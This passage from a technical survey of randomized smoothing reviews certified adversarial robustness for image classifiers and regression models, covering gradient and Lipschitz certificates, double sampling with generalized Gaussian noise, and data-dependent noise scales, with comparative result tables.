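Levine and colleagues found modest improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mostly with a million runs per image and mostly for images whose certificates were already small. Images with large certificates typically lost less than 1%. The improvements were larger at higher noise scales, where p_A is lower. In their abstract, they describe the overall gain as marginal.

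### Gradient certificates for regression

The gradient helps more when the model predicts a number instead of a class. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) study a smoothed model that returns the average of f over noisy copies of the input. They certify a distance within which this average changes by at most a tolerance ε.

A number has no built-in limits like those of a probability, so they begin with the variance C of f's output under noise. From the variance alone, the certified radius is

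σ√(ln(1 + ε²/C)).

To add the gradient, split the variation of f into a linear part and a remainder. The linear part has slope G and accounts for σ²G² of the variance. A perturbation of length R shifts its average by at most RG. The remainder has a variance of at most C − σ²G², and its average shifts most when it is proportional to the density ratio with the constant and linear parts taken out. The largest total shift is

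RG + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²),

and the certified radius is the R at which this equals ε.

If the tolerance is a tenth of the standard deviation of f's output, the variance alone gives a radius of 0.10σ, and knowing that the gradient is zero raises it to 0.37σ. With a tolerance of half a standard deviation, the radius rises from 0.47σ to 0.80σ. As with a classifier close to a tie, when only a small change is allowed, the radius depends almost entirely on the bound on the gradient, so knowing that the gradient is zero increases the radius a lot.

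Zhang and Frank tested this on 100 rotated images of handwritten digits and 100 photographs of faces. The model predicts the angle of each digit with a tolerance of 10°, and the age of each face with a tolerance of six years. In both tests they also used the mean output and its known range. They compared their method with α-smoothing, an earlier certificate based on how often the outputs fall in an accepted range, using the best noise scale for each method.

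| Task | α-smoothing | Variance, no gradient | Variance and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of a digit | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.210 |
| Age of a face | 0.817 | 1.651 | 2.152 |

The values are average certified ℓ2 radii. For the digits, part of the gain comes from being able to use more noise. The best noise scale was 0.06 without the gradient and 0.75 with it.

These certificates give weaker guarantees than those for classification. The confidence level was 90% instead of 99.9%, and the confidence intervals are exact only in the limit of many samples because no equivalent of the Clopper–Pearson bound is available for variances and gradients. In a separate check on the digits at σ = 0.5, an attack succeeded inside the certified radius for two of the 100 images, which Zhang and Frank attribute to sampling error. The certificates were conservative for most of the others. The attack search gave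 a definite distance for 82 images, and that distance averaged 3.4 times the certified radius.

### Base classifiers that cannot change abruptly

A gradient certificate uses a measured v and requires no assumptions about f. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* instead assumes that f is Lipschitz. Here f returns a score between 0 and 1 for class A, and the score changes by at most L, the Lipschitz constant, per unit of distance.

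This limit rules out the half-space's jump from 1 to 0. The steepest score it allows is a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/L. The theorem in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* bounds the slope of v by the slope this ramp would produce.

The resulting radius has a simple description. A ramp is what a jump looks like after blurring it with uniform noise of width 1/L. So adding Gaussian noise to the ramp has the same effect as adding both kinds of noise to a jump. With two classes, the certified radius is the distance that the sum of a Gaussian draw and a uniform draw stays below with probability p_A. The uniform draw has a variance of 1/(12L²), so the radius grows by a factor of roughly

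√(1 + 1/(12L²σ²)).

For the paper's example values of L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the radius at p_A = 0.9 rises 17%, from 0.154 to 0.180. At σ = 0.5, the same L adds only 1%.

The difficulty is finding a valid L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the network's layers takes little computation and gives a valid bound. That bound is usually far too large, unless the network was designed to keep it small. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* compares these products with local estimates, which come from searching near an image for the steepest change. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula above to each local estimate.

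| Network | Noise in training | Product of layers | Local estimate of L | σ when smoothing | Increase in radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 0.12 | 12% |
| ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 3 × 10¹² | 25 | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 1 × 10¹¹ | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.3% |

LiResNet is built to have a small Lipschitz constant, and ResNet-110 is the ordinary kind of network that Cohen and colleagues used. A local search can miss the steepest point, so its result may be too small, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* says that its improved radii are approximations, not guarantees. The product of 6 would give a valid certificate for LiResNet with an increase of about 8%, but the product gives no measurable increase for ResNet-110.

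The paper argues that ignoring the smoothness of f partly explains why classifiers appear more robust under attack than their certificates prove. On CIFAR-10, its adjusted curve for LiResNet lies closer to the accuracy measured under attack, although the attack targeted the base network rather than the smoothed classifier. The explanation looks too weak for the ordinary network, because even if the local estimate of 25 held everywhere, it would add only 0.1% to a radius that, judging by attacks, is often too small by half or more.

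## Measuring the classifier under a second noise distribution

A gradient takes many samples to estimate because it has d entries. A probability takes far fewer, and it can be measured under noise other than the noise that defines g. One can also run f on copies of x with a second kind of noise, count how often it returns A, and search for the worst-case classifier that fits both counts. The extra measurement doesn't reduce accuracy, because g still uses only the first noise to make predictions.

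In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li and colleagues turned this idea into a certificate and proved that its radius can grow like √d. Their theorem is consistent with the dimension limits because it relies on an assumption about f and on a different smoothing noise.

### The worst case under two constraints

Let p(z) and q(z) be the densities of noisy copies of x under the first and second noise, and let q_A be the probability that f returns A under the second. Write h(z) = 1 where a classifier returns A and 0 where it returns B, with values in between for random outputs. The worst-case classifier minimizes A's vote at x + δ,

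∫ h(z) p(z − δ) dz,

subject to ∫ h(z) p(z) dz = p_A and ∫ h(z) q(z) dz = q_A.

This is a linear program with one unknown for every point of the input space. Its dual problem has only two unknowns, the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂. Whatever their values, every h that fits the two measurements gives A a vote of at least

λ₁p_A + λ₂q_A − ∫ max(0, λ₁p(z) + λ₂q(z) − p(z − δ)) dz.

To see why, subtract ∫ h(z)(λ₁p(z) + λ₂q(z) − p(z − δ)) dz from λ₁p_A + λ₂q_A, which leaves exactly A's vote, and note that no h can make the subtracted integral larger than the one above. Li and colleagues prove that the best multipliers make the bound exact. The worst-case classifier then returns A wherever

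p(z − δ) < λ₁p(z) + λ₂q(z).

In the theorem, the second noise distribution q is the first distribution p truncated to noise vectors of length at most T. Up to that length, q is a constant multiple of p, and beyond it q is zero. With Gaussian noise, the worst-case boundary is therefore still flat, but it can lie at one distance from x for noise vectors up to length T and at another for longer ones.

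Suppose that p_A = 0.9 for the frog and that f correctly returns A on the shortest 60% of the noise vectors. A short shift hardly changes the length of a noise vector, so the short vectors alone give A a majority until the shift reaches about 4.5σ. Without the information about length, p_A = 0.9 certifies a radius of 1.28σ.

### Sampling error in two probabilities

Li and colleagues split the usual 100,000 copies equally between the two kinds of noise and allot half of the 0.1% error allowance to each kind. This produces an interval for p_A and another for q_A, and the certificate must hold for every pair of values in the two intervals.

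The second measurement raises the guaranteed vote if the measured interval for q_A excludes the q_A of the half-space that limits the ordinary certificate. Otherwise, f might still be that half-space, and the guaranteed vote stays the same. Li and colleagues show that this vote is a convex function of p_A and q_A, so they can find its minimum on the edge of the rectangle of possible values with a few ordinary one-probability calculations. They then search for the multipliers and the largest radius. These steps add 3 to 11 seconds per image, compared with about 200 seconds of sampling for an ImageNet image.

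Sampling still limits the certified radius. Even if all 50,000 copies under the second noise return A, f could return B on one such copy in 6,600, and in the worst case all of these errors lie in the direction of the attack. For Gaussian noise and a truncated copy of it, the half-space argument that bounded the gradient certificate gives the same limit of 3.81σ, so the 4.5σ in the example cannot be reached.

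### The √d theorem

The theorem assumes that f returns the right class for essentially every noise vector in a ball around x, where the ball contains some fixed share of Gaussian noise with scale σ. In high dimension, this share barely affects the ball's radius T, which is close to σ√d whether the ball contains 10% or 90% of the noise vectors.

The smoothing noise is a generalized Gaussian with density proportional to

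‖ε‖^(−2k) exp(−‖ε‖²/(2σ′²)), where σ′ = σ√(d/(d − 2k)).

The second noise distribution differs from the generalized Gaussian family in the section on ℓ∞, whose coordinates are independent. The second distribution has the same mean squared length as ordinary Gaussian noise, dσ². The theorem requires m = d − 2k to be between 1 and 30, and the squared length is dσ²/m times a chi-square draw with m degrees of freedom. With m = 8, which Li and colleagues use for ImageNet, the middle 80% of noise vectors have lengths from 0.66 to 1.29 times σ√d. For Gaussian noise in the same dimension, the middle 80% have lengths within about 0.25% of σ√d.

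Under these conditions, and for large enough d, double sampling with exact probabilities certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least

0.02σ√d.

The growth comes from the skewed distribution of lengths. As in the earlier ball example, a shift δ adds about ‖δ‖² to the squared length of a typical noise vector. A keeps its majority as long as the median squared length plus ‖δ‖² stays below T², which is about dσ². For m = 8, the median squared length is 0.918dσ², so the shift can be as large as √0.082 σ√d, or about 0.29σ√d. The constant 0.02 is therefore far below the limit. The same calculation gives a limiting constant of 0.15 for m = 30 and 0.74 for m = 1.

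With Gaussian noise the median and the mean are almost equal, so there is no such room. If f returns A exactly on a ball, g's true robust radius grows only like d^(1/4), and no certificate can exceed it. Li and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise no method can certify a radius of c√d for such an f, however small the constant c. Their proof covers only classifiers whose region for A is the ball itself, although they describe the result as a limit on any certification method. A constant classifier, for example, has no such limit.

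The table separates the effect of the second measurement from that of the new noise. It uses the same ball for both kinds of noise, chosen so that p_A is 99% under Gaussian noise. If the second noise covers exactly this ball, the two exact probabilities determine f completely, so double sampling certifies the true radius.

| Dimension | Smoothing noise | p_A | Radius from p_A alone | Radius from both probabilities |
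|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | Gaussian | 99% | 2.33σ | 13.6σ |
| 3,072 | Generalized, m = 12 | 61% | 0.26σ | 18.8σ |
| 150,528 | Gaussian | 99% | 2.33σ | 36σ |
| 150,528 | Generalized, m = 8 | 57% | 0.17σ | 117σ |

For the frog, most of the gain comes from the second measurement, and the new noise adds a further 38%. At ImageNet's size, the new noise more than triples the radius. With the second measurement, the radius grows as d^(1/4) instead of staying constant, and adding the new noise makes it grow as √d. But the new noise lowers p_A to not much more than half, because many of its vectors are long enough to leave the ball.

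None of the large radii in the last column can be certified from a finite sample. Under the generalized Gaussian, the worst-case classifier's few errors can still lie undetected in the attack's path, which with 100,000 copies again limits the radius to a little under 4σ. In simulations by Li and colleagues, sampling error quickly suppressed the √d growth, although double sampling still certified more than the ordinary method.

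They also simulated classifiers that are wrong on a share exp(−d^a) of the noise in the ball, for a from 0.1 to 0.5. The radius still grew with dimension, roughly like d^(a/1.18). But establishing that the error share is so small takes more than exp(d^a) copies. At a = 0.3, that is about 70,000 copies for the frog and 3 × 10¹⁵ for an ImageNet image.

Li and colleagues' evidence that real networks meet the assumption comes from 100 ImageNet images and one network, trained by Salman and colleagues. For a significant share of the images, the network was almost always correct under noise of length up to about σ√d. The theorem requires more than this, and the ceiling shows how much the difference matters.

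### Gains on real networks

Li and colleagues compared the one-probability and two-probability certificates on 1,000 test images from each dataset. Both certificates used generalized Gaussian smoothing and 100,000 copies per image. Each cell gives certified accuracy first with one probability, then with two, for the best of three noise scales.

| Images | Training | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
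|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noisy images | 41.3%, 42.7% | 18.9%, 20.6% | 4.1%, 6.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 50.9%, 52.5% | 32.3%, 35.2% | 13.8%, 15.3% | 5.1%, 6.5% |
| ImageNet | Noisy images | 47.0%, 48.4% | 33.2%, 35.3% | 13.7%, 18.7% | 3.6%, 5.7% |
| ImageNet | Consistency | 49.8%, 52.4% | 36.8%, 39.3% | 19.1%, 22.6% | 8.5%, 10.4% |

The gains are consistent but modest. They are larger for an ImageNet network trained with ordinary Gaussian noise and then smoothed with generalized noise, where the radii are about twice as long. Li and colleagues explain that training on the generalized noise raises certified accuracy overall but favours the one-probability certificate.

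The ordinary certificate with ordinary Gaussian noise is a fairer baseline. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, with strong training, it does as well as double sampling or slightly better. *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) independently repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments and tested both kinds of noise. These are its CIFAR-10 results for noisy training at σ = 0.5.

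| Smoothing noise | Certificate | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Gaussian | One probability | 38.8% | 16.4% | 2.7% |
| Generalized Gaussian | Two probabilities | 40.6% | 20.2% | 4.7% |
| Gaussian | One probability | 41.2% | 20.8% | 8.8% |
| Gaussian | Two probabilities | 41.1% | 20.4% | 8.5% |

The reproduction confirms that double sampling helps with generalized Gaussian noise, but the improvement makes up for only part of the loss from changing the noise. The plain Gaussian certificate is still the best at all three radii.

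With Gaussian noise, using the second probability made the results slightly worse. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to theoretical limits of the method, and the lengths of the noise vectors suggest a more specific reason. At the frog's dimension, the smoothing noise vectors have lengths near 55σ, while those of the second noise, which had a scale of 0.8σ, have lengths near 44σ. Each varies by less than σ, so the two kinds of noise almost never reach the same points. The labels under one therefore don't usefully constrain the labels under the other, and half of the copies are wasted. The generalized Gaussian avoids this because its lengths vary so much that two versions with different scales overlap.

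### Later noise families

*Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* replaces the exponent 2 in the generalized Gaussian with η, so that the density contains exp(−‖ε‖^η/(2s^η)) for a suitable scale s. It proves the same 0.02σ√d bound for a range of exponents below 2, under the same assumption about f. In most cases, the constant it calculates is larger for smaller η. This fits the argument above, because a smaller exponent makes the lengths more skewed and moves their median further below the mean.

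On real networks, the order was reversed. With double sampling on ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 3.0 was 0.5% for η = 1, 6.1% for η = 2 and 10.1% for η = 8. The paper attributes this to real classifiers not satisfying the assumption well enough. A larger η also makes the lengths more alike, so the noise behaves more like an ordinary Gaussian. The ordinary Gaussian did better still, at 11.4%, even though all the networks had been trained on the generalized Gaussian with η = 2.

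The paper also changes the exponent of the ordinary Gaussian, without the extra factor ‖ε‖^(−2k). This makes almost no difference to the certificate. In high dimension, noise vectors from all of these distributions lie in a thin shell and point in random directions, so the certificates are nearly the same as the one from Cohen and colleagues' formula.

Another possible improvement is for the double-sampling certificate to also use the runner-up class. Li and colleagues certify a radius only while A's worst-case vote is above one half, which rules out any image with p_A below one half. Using the runner-up class would remove this restriction, and might help more under generalized noise, which tends to lower p_A. Li and colleagues describe this extension as straightforward but avoid it because of the sampling it requires.

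### Many noise distributions and the shape of the boundary

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* examines how much more one could learn about a classifier from many noise distributions. It first shows what one cannot learn from a single probability, using noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r. Suppose f returns B inside a cone with its tip at x and A everywhere else. The best attack moves along the cone's axis.

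As the cone narrows towards a line, f returns A almost everywhere, so the true vote for A after the attack approaches 100%. The one-probability certificate cannot reflect this because its noise never lands outside the ball, so the certificate must hold even if f returns B at every point outside. Its lower bound on A's vote therefore includes only the overlap between the original ball and the shifted one. For an attack whose length is a fixed fraction of r, this overlap tends to zero as d grows, and the certificate can underestimate A's vote by almost 100 percentage points.

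The error grows as the cone gets sharper, and the paper concludes that current certificates do not account for the curvature of the decision boundary. The effect of dimension depends on how the attack length scales. Uniform noise in a ball of radius r has a standard deviation σ of about r/√d per coordinate, so an attack of length r/10 grows relative to σ as d increases. If the attack length is instead a fixed multiple of σ, the overlap approaches a constant. However, the share of the ball taken up by a cone of any fixed angle below 90° approaches zero as d increases, so its true vote approaches 100% while the certificate stays the same.

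The paper then proves that measuring f under enough noise distributions can bring the certificate arbitrarily close to the perfect one, which uses full knowledge of f. For smoothing noise drawn uniformly from a cube, the proof divides the space into small cubes and measures f under uniform noise on each of them. If f returns A with probability 1 on a small cube, it returns A everywhere in that cube except on a set of zero volume. The certificate counts only such cubes as A. As the cubes shrink, the union of those counted as A fills A's region, and the guaranteed vote approaches the true one.

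The number of cubes grows exponentially with d. At the frog image's dimension, halving each side of a single cube produces about 10⁹²⁵ pieces. The proof also assumes exact probabilities, but no finite sample can show that f returns A on an entire cube. Even with exact probabilities, the method requires finding one multiplier for each noise distribution, which the paper describes as a hard optimization problem. The paper offers partial remedies, such as using Gaussian measurements, for which the required integrals reduce to two dimensions. It does not report certified radii for any trained network.

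Fewer distributions are enough when something is already known about f. For example, if the boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at a given point, two uniform distributions on balls of different sizes determine its angle. Li and colleagues prove that one extra distribution gives the perfect certificate for two classes, provided it covers exactly the region where f returns one of them. But choosing that distribution requires already knowing the region we are trying to measure.

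Double sampling provides much less information than a grid of cubes. Both noise distributions are centred on x and have no preferred direction, so they can show only how A's share of the labels varies with distance from x. Even infinitely many such distributions could not show whether the B labels at a given distance are concentrated in the direction of one attack or spread across all directions. If f returned A on 99% of points at every distance, the certified radius under Gaussian noise would remain about 2.33σ, even if the other 1% were spread so evenly that no attack could succeed.

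### Which premise these results drop

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* argues that the known limits come from the certificates, not from smoothing itself. This is true of limits that assume a certificate uses class probabilities under only one noise distribution. Double sampling does not make this assumption, so its √d theorem does not refute the results of Kumar, Wu and their colleagues.

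The √d theorem also makes an assumption about f. Its certificate is valid for any base classifier, but the radius is guaranteed to grow only if f is correct throughout the ball. The theorem of Blum and colleagues is about guarantees that hold for every f whose top class has a large enough lead, including the half-space, so both theorems can be true of the same noise.

Changing the certificate is not always enough. For the ball-shaped region with Gaussian noise, the true radius grows more slowly than √d, so its ℓ∞ equivalent shrinks as d grows, whatever one measures. The generalized Gaussian in theory keeps the ℓ∞ radius at a constant multiple of σ, but sampling removes this advantage. At an ℓ2 radius of 3.0, or about two brightness steps in ℓ∞, the best ImageNet result of Li and colleagues is 10.4%, well below the 29% that ordinary Gaussian certificates had reached by 2025.

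## Letting the noise depend on the input

When every input gets the same noise scale σ, any choice of σ trades accuracy against certified radius. Data-dependent smoothing replaces σ with a function σ(x) that gives less noise to inputs near a decision boundary than to inputs far from one.

A one-dimensional example shows why a small σ can be better at some inputs and a large σ at others. Suppose that f returns B between −1 and 1 and A everywhere else on the number line. With σ = 0.25, g has almost the same boundaries as f, but the radius certified from 100,000 noisy copies is at most 0.95 at the input 5, whose nearest boundary is 4 away. With σ = 2, the certified radius at 5 is about 4, but B gets only 38% of the vote even at 0, so g never returns B.

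Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, searched for the best σ for each image. The search lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.37 for one example image and raised it from 0.25 to 0.42 for another.

### Why the usual formula fails

The obvious method is unsound. It chooses σ(x), estimates p_A with that much noise, and reports a radius of σ(x)Φ⁻¹(p_A). The theorem of Cohen and colleagues compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise, but this method chooses a new σ for the attacked input x + δ, so the theorem doesn't apply to the vote there.

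The example above shows how this fails for a rule that finds the winning class at σ = 0.25, then picks the σ between 0.25 and 5 that gives this class the largest certified radius. At the input 5, the class is A and the rule picks σ = 5. A gets 90.3% of the vote, so the formula gives a radius of 5 × 1.30 = 6.5, which covers every input from −1.5 to 11.5. At the input 0, the class is B and the rule picks σ = 0.25, which gives B 99.99% of the vote. The predicted class therefore changes well inside the claimed radius, even though both probabilities are exact.

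The radius of 6.5 is correct for a different classifier, the one that uses σ = 5 everywhere. That classifier returns A at 0, where B gets only 16% of the vote.

Súkeník and colleagues construct the same kind of failure in two dimensions, with a disc of radius 1 and an input 50 away from its centre. The radius in the formula keeps growing with σ, so a search that runs long enough will return a radius large enough to include the disc.

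The rule in the example is essentially the one Alfarra and colleagues propose, with limits on σ. They acknowledge that the ordinary certificate does not cover it. As they state it, the rule also keeps every prediction the same as at the starting σ, so it can't move g's decision boundary or increase the true robust radius. It can increase only the claimed radius.

### The worst case when σ differs between two points

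Súkeník and colleagues worked out what one can certify when the noise scale is σ₀ at x and σ₁ at x + δ. They use the Neyman–Pearson lemma again, so the worst-case classifier returns B wherever the noise density around x + δ is large relative to the density around x. With equal noise scales, the boundary of this region is flat. With unequal ones, it is a sphere:

- If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, B's region is a ball centred at x + δσ₀²/(σ₀² − σ₁²), which lies beyond x + δ.
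- If σ₁ is larger than σ₀, B's region is everything outside a ball whose centre lies behind x.

In high dimension, the change in σ can flip the answer even if the attacker barely moves the input. For the frog with p_A = 0.99, as δ shrinks to zero and σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, B's region becomes the ball around x that contains the shortest 1% of the noise vectors. The lengths of noise vectors vary very little in 3,072 dimensions, so a slight cut in σ puts many more of them inside the ball. B's share of the vote rises from 1% to 6% if σ₁ is 1% below σ₀, and B wins if σ₁ is 3% below.

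The KL divergence gives another way to see this. For two Gaussians with the same centre and a ratio of ρ between their noise scales, it equals

(d/2)(ρ² − 1 − ln ρ²).

For the frog, this divergence is about 0.3 nats when σ rises by 1% and 7.6 nats when it rises by 5%. (A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural.) Shifting the input by δ at a constant σ produces a divergence of ‖δ‖²/(2σ²). A 1% change in σ is therefore about as detectable as a shift of 0.78σ, and a 5% change is about as detectable as a shift of 3.9σ, which is larger than any shift that 100,000 copies can certify.

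For small changes, the two effects combine like perpendicular sides of a triangle. If σ changes by a fraction e, A is guaranteed to keep its majority roughly as long as

‖δ‖²/σ² + 2d·e² < Φ⁻¹(p_A)².

Súkeník and colleagues prove a precise lower limit on σ₁/σ₀, below which no shift, however small, can be certified. The table compares their limits with an exact calculation for CIFAR-10. Their ImageNet values assume 256 × 256 pixel images.

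| p_A | CIFAR-10, proven limit | CIFAR-10, exact | ImageNet, proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.961 | 0.970 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.953 | 0.961 | 0.994 |
| 0.99993 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.993 |

Even for an ImageNet image at the sampling ceiling, σ can fall by less than 1% anywhere within the certified radius.

They also prove that for a given σ₀ and p_A, varying σ never gives a larger certificate of this kind than keeping it constant. The half-space classifier is still consistent with p_A, and once the attack moves the centre of the noise across its boundary, B has a majority at any noise scale. So any benefit has to come from choosing a better σ₀ for each input, and it must outweigh the reduction in the certificate from varying σ.

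### Gains from a slowly varying σ

To get a valid certificate, Súkeník and colleagues require ln σ(x) to change by at most r per unit of distance. At distance R from x, σ then lies between σ₀exp(−rR) and σ₀exp(rR). They prove that the two extremes are the worst cases, so the procedure only has to check those two values at each distance. By the approximation above, the certified radius is about

σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A) / √(1 + 2d·r²σ₀²).

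For the frog and r = 0.01, the loss compared with a constant σ is 0.4% at σ₀ = 0.12, 2% at 0.25 and 7% at 0.5. This fits the paper's finding that the method does worse relative to constant noise as σ grows.

Higher resolution doesn't help. The distance between two typical images grows like √d, so σ must grow like √d too, and r then has to shrink like 1/d. The relative difference between the two images' noise scales therefore has to shrink like 1/√d.

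In their experiments, σ depends on how isolated an image is:

σ(x) = σ_b·exp(r(D(x) − m)),

where D(x) is the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, and σ_b and m are constants. The idea is that isolated images tend to lie far from a decision boundary. On synthetic data designed to have this property, choosing σ this way raised accuracy from 94.3% to 96.0% in 2 dimensions and from 71.3% to 72.6% in 180. In 400 dimensions, accuracy stayed at 62.3%.

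On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.01, the method certified more images than a constant σ of 0.12 or 0.25, mostly by softening the sudden drop at the sampling ceiling. But σ(x) was on average about 5% larger than the constant. When Súkeník and colleagues raised the constant by 5% to match, the advantage in certified accuracy disappeared. Accuracy on unattacked images also differed by at most 0.1 percentage points at all three noise scales they tested. The original gain therefore came from using slightly more noise, and letting the noise vary had no measurable benefit. They could not test ImageNet because the calculation becomes numerically unstable in so many dimensions.

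### Remembering earlier inputs

Alfarra and colleagues let σ vary freely and instead use a memory to enforce consistency. The system stores every input it has classified, along with the input's answer and certified ball. If a new input falls inside a stored ball, the system gives it the stored answer and shrinks its ball to fit inside the stored one. If the new input falls outside every stored ball but its ball overlaps one with a different answer, the system shrinks the new ball until the two no longer overlap.

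No two certified balls can then contradict each other, but the answers depend on the order in which inputs arrive. In the one-dimensional example, if the input 5 comes first, its ball extends from −1.5 to 11.5, and the system must later answer A at 0, although f returns B everywhere near 0. If 0 comes first, the system answers B there with a radius of 0.96, and the radius at 5 shrinks from 6.5 to 4.04.

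The reported gains are large with the training method of Cohen and colleagues. Each fixed-noise figure below is the best result from three noise scales at that radius.

| Images | Radius | Fixed σ | σ per image | σ per image, also in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 47.8% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 20.2% | 27.6% | 29.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49.0% | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19.4% | 23.4% | 25.0% |

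Alfarra and colleagues never found two overlapping balls with different answers, so the memory changed none of these radii. Each radius is the value the ordinary formula gives for the chosen σ.

Súkeník and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison meaningless. Once the memory provides the guarantee, any other way of assigning radii would be as valid as the formula. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 are so far apart that each could have a radius of 4 or 5 without any overlap, so a lack of overlaps is no evidence that the radii describe how the classifier behaves.

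The memory also has to grow with every query, and two devices running the same network can give different answers unless they share the memory. An attacker can exploit the order in which inputs arrive, because the guarantee for a clean image doesn't help if the attacked copy arrives first. Súkeník and colleagues raise similar objections to a method by Wang and colleagues (2021), which divides the input space into regions with a constant σ as test inputs arrive.

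### Trying several noise scales in turn

Jeong and Shin avoid the memory with a cascade of smoothed classifiers, each with its own fixed σ. The cascade tries the largest σ first. It returns a class if that class wins a clear majority, and otherwise moves to the next smaller σ.

Since every stage has a constant σ, the Lipschitz property that Salman and colleagues proved applies to each one. The answer stays the same under an attack if the stage that answered keeps its top class and every earlier stage still has no majority. If the answering stage has noise scale σ and top-class probability p, its top class cannot change within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p). If an earlier stage has noise scale σ′ and its most common class has probability q below one half, no majority can appear there within σ′Φ⁻¹(1 − q). The certified radius is the smallest of these distances.

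An earlier stage that came close to a majority can therefore make the certified radius very small. With σ′ = 1, a share of 0.4 limits the radius to 0.25, and a share of 0.49 limits it to 0.025, however confident the later stage is.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues point out another weakness of the cascade. It always uses the largest σ that gives an answer, even if a smaller one would give a larger radius. Certification time also varies between inputs. With 10,000 copies per stage on CIFAR-10, it was 14 seconds for images that stopped at the first stage and 42 seconds for those that needed all three.

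### Keeping σ constant inside the certified ball

Sun and colleagues observe that σ only needs to be constant within the ball being certified. Suppose σ has the same value at every point within distance R_σ of x, and the ordinary formula gives a radius of R_c for that value. Then g's answer cannot change within the smaller of the two distances, because every attacked input there gets the same noise as x and the ordinary certificate applies.

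The proof is short because the data-dependent classifier is identical to an ordinary smoothed classifier inside the ball. The theorem allows σ to jump by a factor of four from one region to the next, which seems to contradict the limit that Súkeník and colleagues found. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of a Lipschitz argument instead of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but the assumption that σ is constant inside the ball matters more. When σ₁ equals σ₀, the worst-case classifier of Súkeník and colleagues is again the half-space, and both arguments give the same radius. Inputs near a jump in σ get a small R_σ.

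The remaining step is to prove that σ(x) is constant near x. Sun and colleagues treat the choice of σ as a classification problem with a few classes, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and solve it with randomized smoothing. A second network, the variance estimator, classifies copies of the image with noise added at a fixed scale of 1.0, and its most common prediction becomes σ. The ordinary certificate for this prediction gives R_σ. Smoothing the main classifier with the chosen σ then gives R_c.

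(Xia and colleagues also use the name dual randomized smoothing, for their image-splitting method.)

The method divides the usual error allowance between the two certificates, which barely reduces the radius. With an estimated p_A of 0.99, 100,000 copies and σ = 1, the radius falls from 2.290 to 2.288. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing and an average of 20.2 for the cascade. Training takes more computation because each training image needs a label giving the σ that suits it best. Computing these labels for ImageNet took 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

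The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies. The first four rows use the same classifier without retraining. The last two use a retrained denoiser (in the cascade) or a retrained classifier (in the dual method).

| Method | σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One σ | 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| One σ | 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
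| One σ | 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Dual | 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 12.7% | 3.5% |
| Cascade, retrained | 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| Dual, retrained | 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

The retrained dual method beats the cascade at every nonzero radius shown. But a single σ of 0.5, without retraining, beats the dual method at every radius up to 1.25. The advantage of the dual method is that one classifier certifies a reasonable share of images at both small and large radii, which no single σ can do.

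The ImageNet results are similar. At radius 1.0, the retrained dual method certified 48.0% of images and the cascade 41.0%, but a constant σ of 0.5 certified 52.4%. At radius 2.0, the dual method fell to 17.0%, compared with 25.2% for the cascade and 24.0% for a constant σ of 1.

The variance estimator is probably the main reason for these losses. It is a smoothed classifier with one global σ, so it has the usual trade-off between accuracy and radius. It classifies every image under heavy noise, and when the vote is close, R_σ is small and limits the final radius. Restricting the estimator to fewer values of σ helps. With only 0.25 and 0.5 available and no retraining, the dual method certified 78.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0, 48.4% at 0.5 and 11.6% at 1.5. That is five percentage points more than a constant σ of 0.5 at radius 0, and about the same at the other two radii. However, with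 these values the method cannot certify any radius above the ceiling for σ = 0.5.

The theorem also allows a different base classifier for each σ, since only one is used inside any certified ball. The estimator then sends each image to a network specialised for one noise level. Sun and colleagues found that improving the specialised networks improved the combined system.

### Adapting to a noisy view of the input

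Lyu and colleagues use differential privacy to let one step of the computation depend on the result of another. The first step receives only a noisy copy of the input. Its result can determine how the second step processes the input, and the second step then adds fresh noise.

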